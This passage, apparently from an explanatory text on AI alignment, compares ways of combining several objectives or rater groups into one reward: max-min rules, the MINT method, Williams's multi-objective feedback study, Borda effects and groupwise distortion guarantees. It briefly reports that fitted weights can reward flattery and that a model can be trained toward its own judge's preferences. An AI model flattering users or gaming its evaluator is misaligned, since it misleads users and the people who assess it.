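Errors in a small group's reward can then affect everyone. If the second group supplied only 25 comparisons, its 62% would have a standard error of about 10 points. A shift of one standard error would change the first row of the table from 20% to about 4% or 32% for all users. With 2,500 comparisons, a shift of one standard error would keep that figure between 18% and 21%. The same error would matter much less in a sum weighted by group size, because a small group has a small weight.

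### One judge for several qualities

If a single judge scores every objective from 0 to 1, the scores at least share a range. *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses such scores to choose training examples. For each turn in a conversation, the starting model writes eight candidate replies, and a second language model scores each one for progress on the task and for emotional quality. The program ranks the replies by the lower of their two scores, then trains the model to prefer the top reply to the bottom one. A reply that scores (0.5, 0.5) therefore ranks above one that scores (0.9, 0.3), even though its two scores add up to less. Ties are common, and the program breaks them by the sum of the two scores.

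The method takes the minimum across objectives for each reply and then averages these minimums, so it is closer to the expected minimum than to the minimum of expected returns. Tu and colleagues tested it on held-out conversations.

| Test | Average lower score before | Average lower score after | Average gap between the scores before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support (406 turns) | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
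| Haggling over a price (103 turns) | 0.583 | 0.657 | 0.177 | 0.135 |

In the emotional-support test, both scores rose from their levels before this training, progress from 0.53 to 0.72 and emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71. This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from ranking replies by their minimum score, since ranking them by the sum might also have helped. The same judge chose the training examples and scored the test, so the model had been trained toward that judge's preferences. This makes it hard to accept the finding that the model's replies were better balanced than those of human supporters.

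In an earlier paper, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) used judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo to train separate reward models for 12 principles, such as factuality, empathy and conciseness. He combined their scores in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, the median and the geometric mean. Every version did much better than training on one general-purpose reward. When GPT-4-Turbo compared GPT-2 models trained with the different rules, the differences were indistinguishable from noise.

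This result suggests that splitting up the reward mattered more than how the parts were recombined. But the judge chose which response was better overall, and a model can do well on that comparison while neglecting one principle. Williams also found that fitting the weights to human choices gave the principle against flattery a negative weight, because people tended to prefer the more flattering response. A weighted sum would then reward flattery, which the minimum never does.

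### Who makes up a group?

Under the max-min rule, a group of three raters counts as much as a group of three million. Splitting a group into two with identical preferences changes nothing, which is an advantage over a sum that gives every group an equal share. But anyone who gets a small group with unusual demands recognised gains great influence. If three raters reward only insults, they will be the worst-off group under any polite model, and training will keep pushing the model to satisfy them. Somebody has to decide whose preferences count before applying the rule.

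Large groups have the opposite problem, because a group's average can hide a member who is served badly. If nine members score 0.8 and the tenth scores 0.1, the average is 0.73 and the tenth member gets no protection. "Worst-off" also has a narrower meaning here than in Rawls's theory. It means the people whose taste in responses the model serves least well, and they may be rich.

Finding groups of raters from the data is difficult even in simulations, although the algorithm in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical responses. Its clusters matched the true groups with a score of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

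Separate reward models still predicted the raters' choices much better than a single one did. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets the majority dominate, but their three groups had 20 raters each, so the experiment is poor evidence about majorities. It does show that one simple reward model can fail when people want incompatible things. The researchers did not train a language model on these rewards.

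### Other ways to handle disagreement

Averaging can go against the majority. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a flexible enough reward model, given unlimited data, ranks responses by how often they win against a randomly chosen alternative, which is an old voting method called the Borda rule. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, C, B and the other 45% rank them C, B, A. Response A wins 55% of its comparisons with the other two, and C wins 72.5%, so the reward model ranks C first although most raters prefer A. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace the raters' split choices on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which would put A first in this example.

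The Borda rule tends to select compromises that few people strongly dislike, which is part of what supporters of max-min want. But its result depends on which alternatives the raters saw. If we remove B from the example, A wins by 55% to 45%.

A system that knows something about its users can avoid part of the conflict by giving them different responses. In the one-state example, if each objective belonged to a different user and each user could get their own action, both could earn 30 instead of 15. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this idea to groups that may overlap, such as students and people over 60. Each group's benchmark is the average utility of its members under the best fixed mix of responses for that group. The paper's algorithm gives every group a guarantee relative to its own benchmark at the same time,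 whereas the max-min rule gives a guarantee only to the lowest group.

The measure of success is *distortion*, the benchmark divided by what the group actually gets. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, or about 93% of its benchmark. Under an existing method, the figure was 1.28, or about 78%. That method offers everyone the same mix, chosen so that no other mix wins more comparisons across the whole population.

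The guarantee is weaker when people choose very consistently, because their choices then show which response they prefer but not by how much. With plenty of data and utilities between 0 and 1, the limit on distortion rises from about 1.08 to 5 as the consistency parameter rises from 1 to 10. Small groups still need more data, since the number of raters required grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population. The designer must also name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. None of this helps when everyone must share one outcome, as drivers do at a junction with a single set of lights.
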